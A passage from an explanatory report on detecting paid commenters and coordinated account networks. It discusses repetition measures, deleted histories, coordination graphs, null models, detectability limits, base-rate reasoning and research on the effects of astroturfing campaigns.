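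Commenters who earn a fixed sum per post also repeat themselves to save effort, and this repetition is easy to count. *Battling the Internet Water Army* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2011), an early study of China's paid posters, ignores words such as "the" and "of" and treats two comments as similar if at least 80% of the remaining words in the shorter one also appear in the other. An account counts as suspicious only if it has at least three similar pairs, because an impatient person on a slow connection may submit the same comment twice.

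People repeat themselves for other reasons too. A regular on a cooking forum who has answered the same beginner's question 40 times will have a standard reply. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, describe Reddit users who repeatedly posted the mushroom emoji on a mass scale, and point out that people also do this by hand.

People paid per post have no reason to answer questions either. An investigator can list the direct questions that other people put to the account and count how many it answered within a week. It helps to count questions about the paid topic separately, because someone who chats about films but never answers a question about the mine is more suspicious than someone who never answers anybody. However, many users switch off notifications, and innocent people have good reason to ignore questions like "How much are they paying you?"

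Chen and colleagues used a similar measure when they counted how many of a user's comments were replies. One of them had registered with a website that hires commenters and worked for it. He found that customers dictated the content, that a task normally had to be finished within three hours, and that staff checked each post before paying for it. Other paid posters earned 30 or 50 cents per approved post, often using a username that the agency supplied and they never used again.

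Chen and colleagues then studied comments on a dispute between two Chinese software companies, 360 and Tencent, in the autumn of 2010. Both companies denied hiring commenters. The researchers read the comments on the news site Sina and picked out 70 users as "potential" paid posters, because many of their comments were meaningless or contradicted each other. They compared these users with 452 others.

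| What Chen and colleagues counted on Sina | Potential paid posters | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| At most half of comments were replies | 84% | 27% |
| Less than 2.5 minutes between comments, on average | 50% | 23% |
| Active on only one day | 61% | 56% |
| Commented on only one news report | 44% | 44% |
| At least six pairs of similar comments | 79% | 4% |

They used these counts to train a program and tested it on another news site, Sohu, where they had labelled 82 users as potential paid posters and 141 as ordinary. With only the first two features, the program found 2 of the 82. With the number of active days and of news reports added, it found 32 but also flagged 33 ordinary users. When similar comments were added as a fifth feature, it found 60 and flagged only 3 ordinary users, an overall accuracy of 89%. Chen and colleagues concluded that no single feature is enough.

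The 89% measures how often the program agreed with the researchers, not how often it correctly identified paid commenters. Nobody had confirmed that any of the 82 received money. The researchers labelled users after reading their comments, and anyone who reads the same sentence six times under one name will naturally become suspicious. This may explain part of the fifth feature's success.

### Deleted and hidden histories

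A paid commenter may delete posts to hide an old campaign from a new audience, as some InfoLeaders had to when they began promoting Moldova Mare. Account sellers can also delete a previous owner's posts. An investigator can measure deletion by comparing two copies of the history made at different times and counting the missing comments by topic. The deletions are worth noting if the missing comments all concern one party and disappeared on the same day, but probably not if they are scattered.

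Deletion by itself is common. Reagle checked posts from March 2022 about five months later and found that users had deleted 48% of their posts on three popular advice forums, 32% on forums about mental health and similar subjects, and about 20% on technology forums. Reagle counted only posts that open threads, so the rates for comments may differ. In interviews, 30 users gave reasons such as not wanting people to find the post on their profile, having solved the problem, or having received hostile replies.

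Moderators also remove posts, so a gap in an account's history does not necessarily mean the author deleted something. On r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, moderators had removed 78% of the posts in Reagle's sample.

Any Reddit user can hide comments from their profile without deleting them from the threads where they were posted. Stuff's *Reddit users hide what deviants they are* (2025) reports that moderators can still see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts or comments in their community or writes to them there. Journalists and ordinary readers don't have this access. A moderator who suspects an account should copy its history during those 28 days.

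Users can also hide their activity in some communities and leave the rest visible, as Social Media Today explains. A hobbyist who hides everything except the knife forums will seem interested only in knives and could be mistaken for a paid commenter, while a paid commenter who hides one forum may seem to have no client. Topic counts from a partly hidden profile are therefore almost useless.

Several moderators told Reddit that spammers use the setting to conceal their activity, and that 28 days is too short to follow a campaign that moves between communities. One moderator no longer talks to anyone whose whole profile is hidden. But another moderator hides their own profile because users angered by their work on LGBT forums have tried to publish their identity and followed them into unrelated discussions. None of the moderators PPC Land quotes says how many ordinary users hide their profiles.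 Until somebody measures that, a hidden history is best treated as missing information rather than as evidence.

### What has changed since the early studies

In the Chinese and Bulgarian studies, people typed or pasted the comments themselves. If a language model rewords a comment, the two versions may share less than 80% of their words, and Chen's most useful feature would then miss them. Language models can also generate small talk, so a varied comment history is now weaker evidence that the commenter is unpaid.

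The Chinese posters often used disposable usernames, whereas aged accounts and commenters' own accounts have years of history. *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up as honest opinions* (Vivek, 2026) reports that Reddit is now using language models against marketers who plant conversations in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

Mihaylov and Nakov's explanation for the narrow vocabulary is now more useful than the word counts, because rewording leaves the points of a brief unchanged. An investigator can list the separate claims an account makes on the suspicious topic, however they are worded, and check whether it ever adds new ones or responds to what others say. If Irena's agency sends her four arguments for the shopping centre, her 30 comments will contain those four and perhaps one or two of her own. Unpaid enthusiasts also have favourite arguments, so the number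 of claims needs a comparison group, like the other counts.

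## Comparing accounts to find a coordinated group

An account with a single comment has no history to measure, but thousands of such accounts may be posting from the same script. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* described a network of 4,484 accounts that had posted 15,284 comments since October 2024. The comments attacked President Sandu and the EU and praised Ilan Shor.

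The accounts averaged 3.4 comments each, but few were close to that average. On Facebook, 4,338 accounts posted 6,095 comments, and most posted only one. On Telegram, 146 accounts posted 9,189 comments, an average of about 63 each. One Telegram account averaged 192 comments a day, so anyone who looked at its history would have been suspicious. But a Facebook account whose only comment urges fellow citizens to stop Sandu could belong to any angry voter.

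The pattern appeared only when DFRLab compared the accounts. It first noticed identical comments on several Moldovan Facebook pages, then found 12 templates that recurred across platforms, including one that appeared word for word 95 times. Every comment in the network also linked to the same Telegram channel. If DFRLab collected the comments by searching for that link, the shared link is not further evidence of coordination, but the templates still are. Many of the Telegram accounts had names that combined one of a few prefixes with random letters and digits, which suggests that software created them in bulk. Comparing accounts can also reveal hired people.

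### Choosing what to compare

Investigators first decide which shared actions count as a connection between two accounts, such as posting the same web address, phrase or hashtag, commenting in the same thread, or replying to the same person. An action is better evidence if unconnected people rarely have it in common. Thousands of voters mention Sandu in their comments, but few would independently link to the same new Telegram channel.

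Spammers vary what they add around a text, so posts need some cleaning before they are compared. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, 2026) studied accounts that posted mainly in Chinese but appeared among the posts that X had classified as Japanese. They first removed emoji, links, spaces and the names of mentioned accounts. The most common text then appeared in 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 had matched exactly before the cleaning.

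The researchers called a text coordinated if more than three accounts posted it and at least one of them posted it more than three times. They flagged an account if coordinated texts made up at least half of its posts. X had suspended 97% of the 734,173 flagged accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so this difference supports the rule but doesn't prove it right.

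The same rule flagged 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts in a single month, compared with 63% of the Chinese-language ones. Some of the Japanese-language accounts may have been spam too, but the rule could also flag a person who wishes followers good morning in the same words every day.

### Linking the accounts

After choosing the action, an investigator can build what researchers call a coordination network:

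1. List each time an account performed the action, with the item involved (the particular link, phrase or thread) and the time.
2. Link two accounts if they acted on the same item within a set time of each other.
3. Give each link a weight that rises with the number of shared items and falls if many other people used those items too.
4. Use software to find groups whose members have more or stronger links with one another than with everyone else.
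5. Compare the result with a null model, to see how often accounts acting independently would produce links as strong.

The time limit in step 2 determines which campaigns the method can find. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested limits from ten seconds to a day on 14 known campaigns. With short limits, the groups found consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts, but some campaigns hardly showed up. A campaign linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates was visible most of the time even with short limits, whereas one from Armenia almost never was. Longer limits revealed slower campaigns but also drew in ordinary users who had shared the same posts later in the day. Since nobody knows a campaign's rhythm in advance, it makes sense to try several limits and report all the results. Even a one-day limit could miss part of a campaign like InfoLeader's, whose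 curators sent some districts a topic two or three days after others.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoid a fixed limit by letting the evidence fade gradually. Each time two accounts act on the same item, they add this amount to the weight of the link:

e^(−βt) / (m − 1)

Here t is the time between the two actions, β sets how quickly the evidence fades, and m is the number of accounts that used the item. Suppose β makes the evidence halve every ten minutes, and two accounts post the same web address ten minutes apart. If only three accounts ever posted that address, the link between the two accounts gains 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. If 1,001 accounts posted it, the gain is 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005.

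### A misspelled hashtag across Europe

Shared mistakes are especially useful for linking accounts because people rarely make the same odd mistake independently. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, a joint investigation by European public broadcasters, examined at least 17.5 million comments on the broadcasters' Instagram and Facebook pages from April 2025 to March 2026. One hashtag about Iran's internet shutdown, #DigitalBlackoutlran, had a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "Iran". The two letters look the same in many fonts, so people who copied the tag probably wouldn't have noticed.

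The misspelled tag appeared on the pages of broadcasters in Austria, Germany, France, Lithuania and Belgium. The Austrian broadcaster ORF found traces of it on Telegram but could not establish where it came from. A text asking readers to "be the voice of Iran" appeared hundreds of times almost unchanged, probably because people received it through messaging apps.

The tag and the text came from a network that supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Most of the broadcasters that found the network concluded that the majority of its accounts probably belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora. A shared mistake shows that people copied from a common source, directly or through one another, but not that anyone paid them. InfoLeader's curators misspelled hashtags on purpose to track paid posts, so the same kind of mistake can come from paid or unpaid posting.

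Other groups in the same comment sections looked much less like volunteers. On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts commented on the same German broadcaster's page with one identical sentence, which expressed the hope that every demonstrator in Iran would be harshly punished. More than 190 of these comments appeared within one minute. The accounts were new, had posted little and seemed to be in India, which fits a commercial seller of engagement. On 2 March, 153 of the 414 comments under a post by another German broadcaster used identical words to call for Muslims to take violent revenge. France 24 found about 7,000 comments on the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand, roughly 1,000 of them posted less than five seconds apart. About 100 of the accounts that posted them were created on the same day.

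ORF also followed a network of more than 180 bots that had posted antisemitic comments on its page. The bots had commented on an influencer's profile too, and the influencer told ORF that those comments came from a Turkish agency. That linked the bots to a seller but did not show who had ordered the antisemitic comments.

### What chance would produce

Two accounts can act very similarly just because both are very active. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compared accounts by the hashtags, links and reposts they had in common, giving more weight to rare ones. They used cosine similarity, which is higher when two accounts are more alike.

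In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 in their hashtag use. To test whether chance could explain this, Silva and colleagues redistributed the hashtags at random, keeping each account's number of uses and, on average, each hashtag's popularity. They did this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the share of these random results that were at least as similar as the real pair. It was below 0.01 for the less active pair, so chance would rarely make them this similar, but above 0.9 for the more active pair, so chance would usually make them at least this similar.

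Under this null model, two accounts that each used hashtags ten times would typically have a similarity of about 0.2, and two that each used them 500 times would exceed 0.9. An investigator who flags every pair above 0.7 will therefore mostly catch accounts that use hashtags often.

A comparison group of real accounts can serve the same purpose. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that campaigns run by 13 states had deliberately interacted with one another on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) checked this claim by comparing the campaigns with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. It ran 197 tests on pairs of states, covering retweets, replies, shared hashtags and other behaviour, and none gave a significant result.

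For example, accounts from the campaign linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed unusually interested in those from Qatar's campaign. But when they were compared with ordinary users, the difference in retweets had a p-value of 0.49, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The original evidence therefore no longer supports cooperation between states, although the comparison may have missed some because the ordinary users were not a perfect match for the campaigns.

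### Why a dense group proves little

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asked when it is possible to find a coordinated group at all. They started by testing each pair of accounts that had acted on the same items:

1. For each shared item, they measured the time from one account's action to the other's next action and averaged these gaps.
2. They moved the actions to random times, as the null model prescribes, and repeated this 100 times. If the average gap was as short as the real one in r of the 100 rounds, the p-value was (r + 1) ÷ 101.
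3. They combined the p-values for all the items a pair shared, so that several mildly surprising coincidences could add up to strong evidence.
4. They converted the result into a score, −ln p − 1, where ln is the natural logarithm. Pairs acting independently average 0, while a p-value of 0.05 scores 2.0 and one of 0.01 scores 3.6.

The investigator chooses the random times in step 2 according to what they are willing to attribute to chance. The researchers tried four null models on 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states and organisations acting for them. They built 199 networks, most of which covered one kind of action in one campaign. The last column shows how many of these networks, according to the researchers' theory, had a signal strong enough for a fast algorithm to detect the campaign.

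| Null model | Where it moves an action | Networks where detection should be easy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Any time in the period when anyone performed that kind of action | 84% |
| Uniform-account | Any time in the account's own active period | 81% |
| Account-activity | Another time on the same day, following the account's usual hours | 54% |
| Item-virality | A time when some account acted on the same item | 36% |

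The first two models flag almost any shared timing as suspicious, even when it arises only because people in one country are awake at the same hours. They also detected synchrony among ordinary accounts in nearly every network. The account-activity model allows for daily habits but not for many people reacting to a new post at once. The item-virality model allows for such reactions, but it can also miss real coordination. If only two accounts in the data shared a post, the model draws only from the times of those two shares, so it can never flag their timing as unusual.

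Under all four models, finding an unusually dense group did not reliably mean finding the campaign. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä used a program that searches a network for the group with the highest scores relative to its size. They then shuffled the scores among the links to see how dense a group chance would produce. Under the account-activity model, the program found a significantly dense group in 190 of the 199 networks, but in only 112 did that group contain significantly more campaign accounts than a random selection of the same size would. The program also found a dense group in 47 of the 51 networks where the campaign's signal was too weak for any method to detect reliably.

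When the researchers combined all kinds of action and used another method, they found groups made up mostly of ordinary accounts. The median share of campaign accounts in these groups was between 4% and 22%, depending on the null model, and the groups' average scores were 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as those of the real campaigns. Ordinary people also form close groups, and shuffling the scores breaks up every close group, whether or not it is a campaign. A network that scores higher than its shuffled version is therefore only shown to be non-random.

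The links between accounts in a real campaign can also be weak. With a one-minute limit, Panayiotou and colleagues found that the largest group in the Egypt and UAE campaign consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the period. The links between these accounts were weak because they rarely shared more than one post within the same minute.

A tight cluster of accounts in a network diagram should therefore be the start of an investigation. The next step is to read what those accounts have posted and compare them with an equally tight cluster of ordinary users.

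### How small a group can be

A small group is hard to find because it contains few pairs of accounts. Ten accounts form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, while a population of 10,000 contains almost 50 million, some of which will look coordinated by chance.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä worked out how strong the signal has to be. The signal is the average score of the pairs in the group. For small groups, its lower limit is approximately

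√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

where n is the number of all accounts and k the number in the group. Below the limit, any test will often be wrong, because its chance of a false alarm and its chance of missing a real group add up to at least 34%.

For 50 accounts among 10,000, n/k is 200, its natural logarithm is about 5.30, and the limit is √(10.6 ÷ 49), or about 0.47. For 10 accounts, the formula gives √(13.8 ÷ 9), or about 1.24. This is too high because the formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable for very small groups. The exact limit in the researchers' model is always below 1, and is about 0.91 for this group.

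A signal above this limit doesn't guarantee that the group can be found. There are more than 10^135 possible groups of 50 among 10,000 accounts, too many to check one by one. Fast methods need a stronger signal, about √n / (k − 1) for groups of this size.

| | 50 accounts among 10,000 | 10 accounts among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Share of the group's pairs with a p-value below 0.05 at that limit | 13% | 21% |
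| Signal needed by a fast method | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| Share of the group's pairs with a p-value below 0.05 at that signal | 37% | 78% |

Only 5% of pairs of independent accounts would look synchronised enough to have a p-value below 0.05. For a fast method to find a team of ten among 10,000 accounts, nearly four in five of the team's pairs would need a p-value that low. Under the account-activity model, none of the 26 campaigns had a signal above 7.4 for any kind of action, and the average signal was 0.73.

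These figures are calculated as if every pair in the group coordinated to the same degree and the pairs' scores were independent, but neither is quite true of real people. In a team of ten, for example, someone who takes a week off weakens the evidence for all nine pairs that include them.

### Combining several kinds of action

People who share a brief may use the same hashtag, link to the same page and reply to the same politician. When the scores for each kind of action are added, evidence of real coordination accumulates, while random coincidences partly cancel out. If M kinds of action give independent evidence of equal strength, adding their scores lowers every limit by a factor of √M. With four kinds, the limit for 50 accounts among 10,000 falls from 0.47 to about 0.23.

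The gain was smaller in the 26 campaigns. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä examined seven kinds of action, but in a typical campaign the average pair of accounts had only 1.34 of them in common. Different members of a campaign also did different things, so adding a less informative kind of action diluted a more informative one. Every campaign that was easy to detect with the combined data was also easy to detect with at least one kind of action alone. Combining helped mainly because nobody had to know in advance which kind would be informative.

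Another choice is how to combine evidence from different kinds of action. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, explain that requiring accounts to coordinate in every kind finds only the most tightly coordinated ones. Accepting coordination in any single kind finds more, but Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues point out that coordinated accounts can then hide among strangers by performing many irrelevant actions, such as random likes.

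### Results for known campaigns

Researchers can test these methods on the data in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024). The data covers the 26 campaigns and more than 300,000 ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags as the campaigns on the same days. The campaigns vary widely in size, with 11 accounts in Bangladesh's and more than 3,600 in the United Arab Emirates'.

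Silva and colleagues used their null model to rank the accounts in nine of these campaigns from most to least suspicious. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the result of a method that links accounts if they use the same hashtag within five minutes. It is one of 20 methods that Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues tested on all 26 campaigns.

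| Campaign | Campaign accounts ranked | Ordinary accounts ranked | Ranking score | Share of campaign accounts in the best group found by hashtag timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 | 81% |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 | 87% |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 | 95% |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 | 86% |
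| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 | 99% |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 | 74% |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 | 100% |

In the campaign called Iran 6, the ranking was worse than guessing because the ordinary accounts were more alike than the campaign's. This may be because Silva and colleagues ignore when accounts act. Hashtag timing produced a group made up entirely of campaign accounts, although it contained only 36% of the campaign. The equivalent group contained 79% of the Cuban campaign and 14% of the one from the United Arab Emirates. However, the researchers chose the best group in each case by using their knowledge of which accounts belonged to the campaign, which an investigator wouldn't have.

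Results were mixed for small campaigns. The researchers' own method, which combines several kinds of action, found 17 of the 31 accounts in the Armenian campaign and flagged no accounts from outside it. In the Bangladesh campaign, the best of the 20 methods found only three of the 11 accounts.

These methods also need a fair amount of data on each account. Silva and colleagues ranked only accounts with at least ten relevant posts that had used at least ten different items also popular with others. Only 124 of the 699 accounts in the China 1 campaign met these conditions. None of the Facebook accounts in DFRLab's network that posted one comment each would have met them.

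Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä's method had a median F1 score of 0.62 out of 1 for reposts, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 earlier methods. However, their method was given the number of accounts to look for, and it worked best with the uniform-account model, one of the two under which almost any shared timing counts as suspicious.

They suspect that the collection makes the task too easy. It includes the whole history of each campaign account but at most 100 posts from each ordinary one, so the timing of posts differs between the two groups for reasons unrelated to coordination. Campaigns that imitated ordinary users well may also be missing because Twitter never caught them. Success on these 26 campaigns is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a careful agency.

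### Fans, activists and breaking news

Coordination is also a normal part of public life. Mannocci and colleagues give activism, boycotts and protests as examples. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues say that a person has to judge whether a group found by their method is malicious or a grassroots movement.

Fans of a singer may post the same link within seconds of its release and repeat one another's jokes for years, so their network will be dense by any measure. The best comparison group is another set of equally keen fans, because any fan club looks organised next to the site's average users. It also helps to check whether the group acts together on unrelated subjects. A fan club usually has one subject, whereas accounts that jointly recommend a bank, defend a mining company and praise a candidate for mayor may work for the same agency.

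Activists often share a toolkit of ready-made texts, images and hashtags. Like a client's brief, it produces identical posts, as happened in the Indian volunteers' hashtag campaigns. If the toolkit is public, finding it explains the wording and may identify the organiser. Investigators can't tell from the network whether anyone was paid.

When major news breaks, such as a president's resignation, thousands of strangers share the same article within minutes. A null model that accounts only for their daily habits will overstate how coordinated they are. One remedy is to compare the timing of two accounts with everyone else's on the same article, as the item-virality model does. Another is to exclude the busiest hours after a major event and check whether the group still stands out.

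The comparison group can be misleading too. Seckin and colleagues warn that the accounts they treated as ordinary may include spammers promoting a cryptocurrency under a popular hashtag. If a method correctly identified those spammers as coordinated, they would be counted as false positives.

### Personalised wording and small teams

If ten people put the same brief into their own words, a search for repeated text finds nothing, so Ichikawa and colleagues limit their study to crude repetition. An investigator can still compare which threads the accounts comment in, whom they reply to and when they post.

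The claims that accounts make can also serve as shared items, but they usually link accounts more weakly. A client who wants a shopping centre will probably supply arguments about jobs and parking, which unpaid supporters also use. In the formula from Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, an item used by 300 accounts counts for about a hundredth as much as one used by four. Like a misspelled hashtag, an unusual claim, such as a false figure for the number of parking spaces, is much more useful.

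Small teams are also harder to detect. Suppose an agency pays Irena and nine of her neighbours to support the shopping centre from their own accounts. Their 45 pairs have little chance of standing out among the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 accounts form, especially if each person posts only once or twice a week. The neighbours also share a town, a language and many of the same threads for innocent reasons, so these similarities don't show that they are coordinating.

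The investigator can improve the odds by searching a smaller population. If only 200 accounts have ever commented on the shopping centre, the lower limit for a team of ten falls from about 0.91 to 0.75. The signal that a fast method needs drops much further, from 11.1 to about 1.6. The investigator has to choose the 200 by topic before checking which accounts seem coordinated. If they add an account because it resembles the suspects, that resemblance can no longer count as evidence.

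## How likely a suspicion is to be right

Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to paid commenters. A moderator has a test that catches 80% of the paid accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- Of the 100 paid accounts, the test flags 80.
- Of the 9,900 unpaid accounts, it flags 495.
- It flags 575 accounts altogether, and 80 of them, or 14%, are paid.

Six in seven of the flagged accounts (86%) are therefore unpaid. Unpaid accounts outnumber paid ones by 99 to 1, so the test flags more unpaid accounts than paid ones even though it flags only 5% of the unpaid accounts. The moderator needs to know the share of flagged accounts that are unpaid. People often confuse this with the 5% error rate and wrongly conclude that a flagged account is 95% likely to be paid.

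If the test wrongly flagged only 0.5% of unpaid accounts, it would produce about 50 false positives instead of 495, and 62% of the flagged accounts would be paid. That percentage also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined accounts that are paid.

| Base rate | Share of flagged accounts that are paid, if the test wrongly flags 5% | The same, if it wrongly flags 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
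| 0.1% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 14% | 62% |
| 5% | 46% | 89% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Researchers often test their methods under the conditions in the bottom row. In the tests of the behaviour-change method, for example, half the accounts belonged to a campaign. If 94% of the accounts that a test flags in such a study belong to a campaign, only 14% of those it flags on the moderator's forum would. The 5% row matches the 200 accounts that commented on Irena's shopping centre, if ten of them work for the agency. Searching a small group of accounts chosen by topic therefore makes each flag more likely to be right.

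### Adding a second signal

Odds make it easier to combine signals. Before any test, the odds that an account is paid are 1 to 99. A flag is 16 times as common among paid accounts as among unpaid ones (80% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. A second, independent signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 99, or about 72%.

Both tests are failed by 64 of the 100 paid accounts and about 25 unpaid ones. A moderator who suspects only these accounts is right much more often, but misses 36 paid accounts instead of 20.

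Two signals are independent if, among unpaid accounts, those that show one are no more likely than the rest to show the other, and the same is true among paid accounts. Signals are seldom independent, because one innocent cause can produce several of them. For example, an unpaid commenter may write mostly about mining, repeat the industry's stock phrases and comment on weekday mornings, all because he is a retired mining engineer.

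If 40% rather than 5% of the unpaid accounts that fail the first test also fail the second, 198 unpaid accounts remain alongside the 64 paid ones. The probability that a remaining account is paid is then 24% instead of 72%.

An investigator can check whether the two signals are independent by running both tests on the comparison group. If they were, about one ordinary account in 400 would fail both (5% of 5%), compared with one in 50 in the example with overlapping signals.

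### Why nobody knows the real rates

The 1%, 80% and 5% in these examples are invented. To measure the real figures, a researcher would need one list of accounts that are certainly paid and another of accounts that certainly aren't.

Lists of paid accounts come from three main sources, all very incomplete. Platform removals contain only accounts the platform already knew how to find. Leaks, like those from Zhanggong and Bulgaria, cover one client at one time. Users' accusations show whom they disliked or distrusted. Paid people who post from their own accounts are mostly missing from all three, although the Zhanggong emails exposed some. A test that catches 80% of the accounts on such a list may therefore catch far fewer people like Irena.

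Platforms also share fewer lists of removed accounts than they used to. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that they often gave outside researchers the data on these accounts. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of removed accounts and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The observatory has since closed, which DiResta blames on political pressure.

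The rate of wrong flags is even harder to establish. To be reasonably sure that it is below 0.5%, a researcher would have to test about 600 unpaid accounts without a wrong flag. The test of the Bulgarian program included only four ordinary users, and the program flagged none of them. A program that wrongly flags half of all unpaid users would get the same result in one of every 16 such tests, on average. Researchers also have to assume that their ordinary users are unpaid, since nobody can prove that about a stranger.

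Without these rates, counting flagged accounts is a poor way to estimate how common paid commenting is. The test in the example flags 5.75% of the forum, nearly six times the true share, and it would still flag 5% if nobody there were paid. Subtracting the expected false positives works only if their rate is known precisely. With the correct rate of 5%, (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives the true share of 1%. Assuming a rate of 4% instead would give 2.3%.

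Bot researchers may have mistaken many ordinary accounts for bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as bots, and did not find a single bot. They concluded that studies relying on the detector Botometer had investigated false positives. They could have missed some convincing bots, but are unlikely to have missed hundreds. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) also noted that the field still had no precise, accepted definition of a social bot.

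### How well people spot paid comments

A fair test of human readers would mix comments known to be paid for with similar unpaid ones. Mihaylov and Nakov's pairs of Bulgarian comments would suit such a test, but they used them to test a program, which was wrong nearly one time in five. If the program misjudged paid and unpaid comments equally often, then on a forum where 1% of comments were paid, only about 4% of the comments it flagged would be paid.

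The evidence about human readers is discouraging, though less direct. The US state legislators and Reddit users who failed to recognise the messages they read were dealing with machine-written text. Hired people should be even harder to recognise, because they really are people.

Users' accusations show what readers find suspicious. In both China and Bulgaria, the people accused tended to argue, while the commentators named in the leaks mostly did not. In these two campaigns, arguing was, if anything, a sign that a commenter was unpaid. Accusations from several users are not much stronger evidence than an accusation from one, because accusers read each other's accusations and often share the same opponents.

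Moderators can use more information than ordinary readers. Reddit's routine moderation caught about half of the Internet Research Agency accounts that had earned karma, but that figure doesn't show how many innocent accounts the same moderation removed.

### What a missed campaign can do

The harm from missing a paid commenter depends on whether the comments change anyone's mind. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian astroturfing comments to 2,353 people. According to Euromaidan Press' *Pro-Kremlin disinformation is often able to influence people’s opinions, research shows*, the researchers invented Facebook previews of news stories about three subjects: the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the 2016 US election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Under each preview they put two comments doubting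 that Russia, or the Syrian government in the case of the gas attack, was responsible.

The comments changed people's opinions and made them less certain. Warning participants beforehand helped only if the warning rebutted the same argument the comments later made, and this protection was gone two weeks later. A related paper, Zerback and Töpfl's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, found that a few such comments can also distort readers' idea of what the public thinks.

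Organisations that expect an astroturfing attack may still benefit from warning people about it. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) found in an experiment with 534 people that such warnings worked better than not responding to the attack.

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) measured how two comments affect engagement with a post. They advertised posts for Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, to about a million Facebook users. Different users saw the same post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by roughly 43% and link clicks by 15%, while supportive comments had little effect.

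In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made people's views of the organisation and its issues less favourable and cut their donations to it by 7.2%. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly.

Real, unpaid users wrote these comments, but the result still applies to paid ones, because readers who don't know about a payment can't allow for it. The result also suggests that a client benefits more from criticism of a rival than from praise under the client's own posts, at least on a subject this divisive. In a survey by Donati and Song, 86% of respondents said they read comments on social media at least sometimes. But in the Facebook experiment, only about three users in a thousand clicked to expand a post that had comments, so the 7.2% can't be applied to everyone who scrolls past.

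A real campaign also has to compete for attention. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. In the month before the vote, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Donald Trump, saw the most.

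Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between this exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. Their study was not an experiment, so it can't rule out a small effect, or one that reached voters through the news.

These results are compatible because the experiments showed people the comments, while the Russian campaign mostly failed to reach people. Many campaigns fail this way. According to DiResta, six networks that Twitter linked to China and Iran posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 US midterm elections, and 84% of those tweets received no likes. An undetected campaign is likely to matter more where there is little else to read, such as under a local news story about a shopping centre, where ten paid neighbours could write most of the comments.

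### The accusation against opponents of data centres

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. The posts claimed that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid, and some included AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich. Axios headlined its report *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although it called organic opposition "very real" in the article.

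Darren Linvill of Clemson University then looked for the posts by searching data from suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, and Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". X's announcement about the posts had 3.2 million views.

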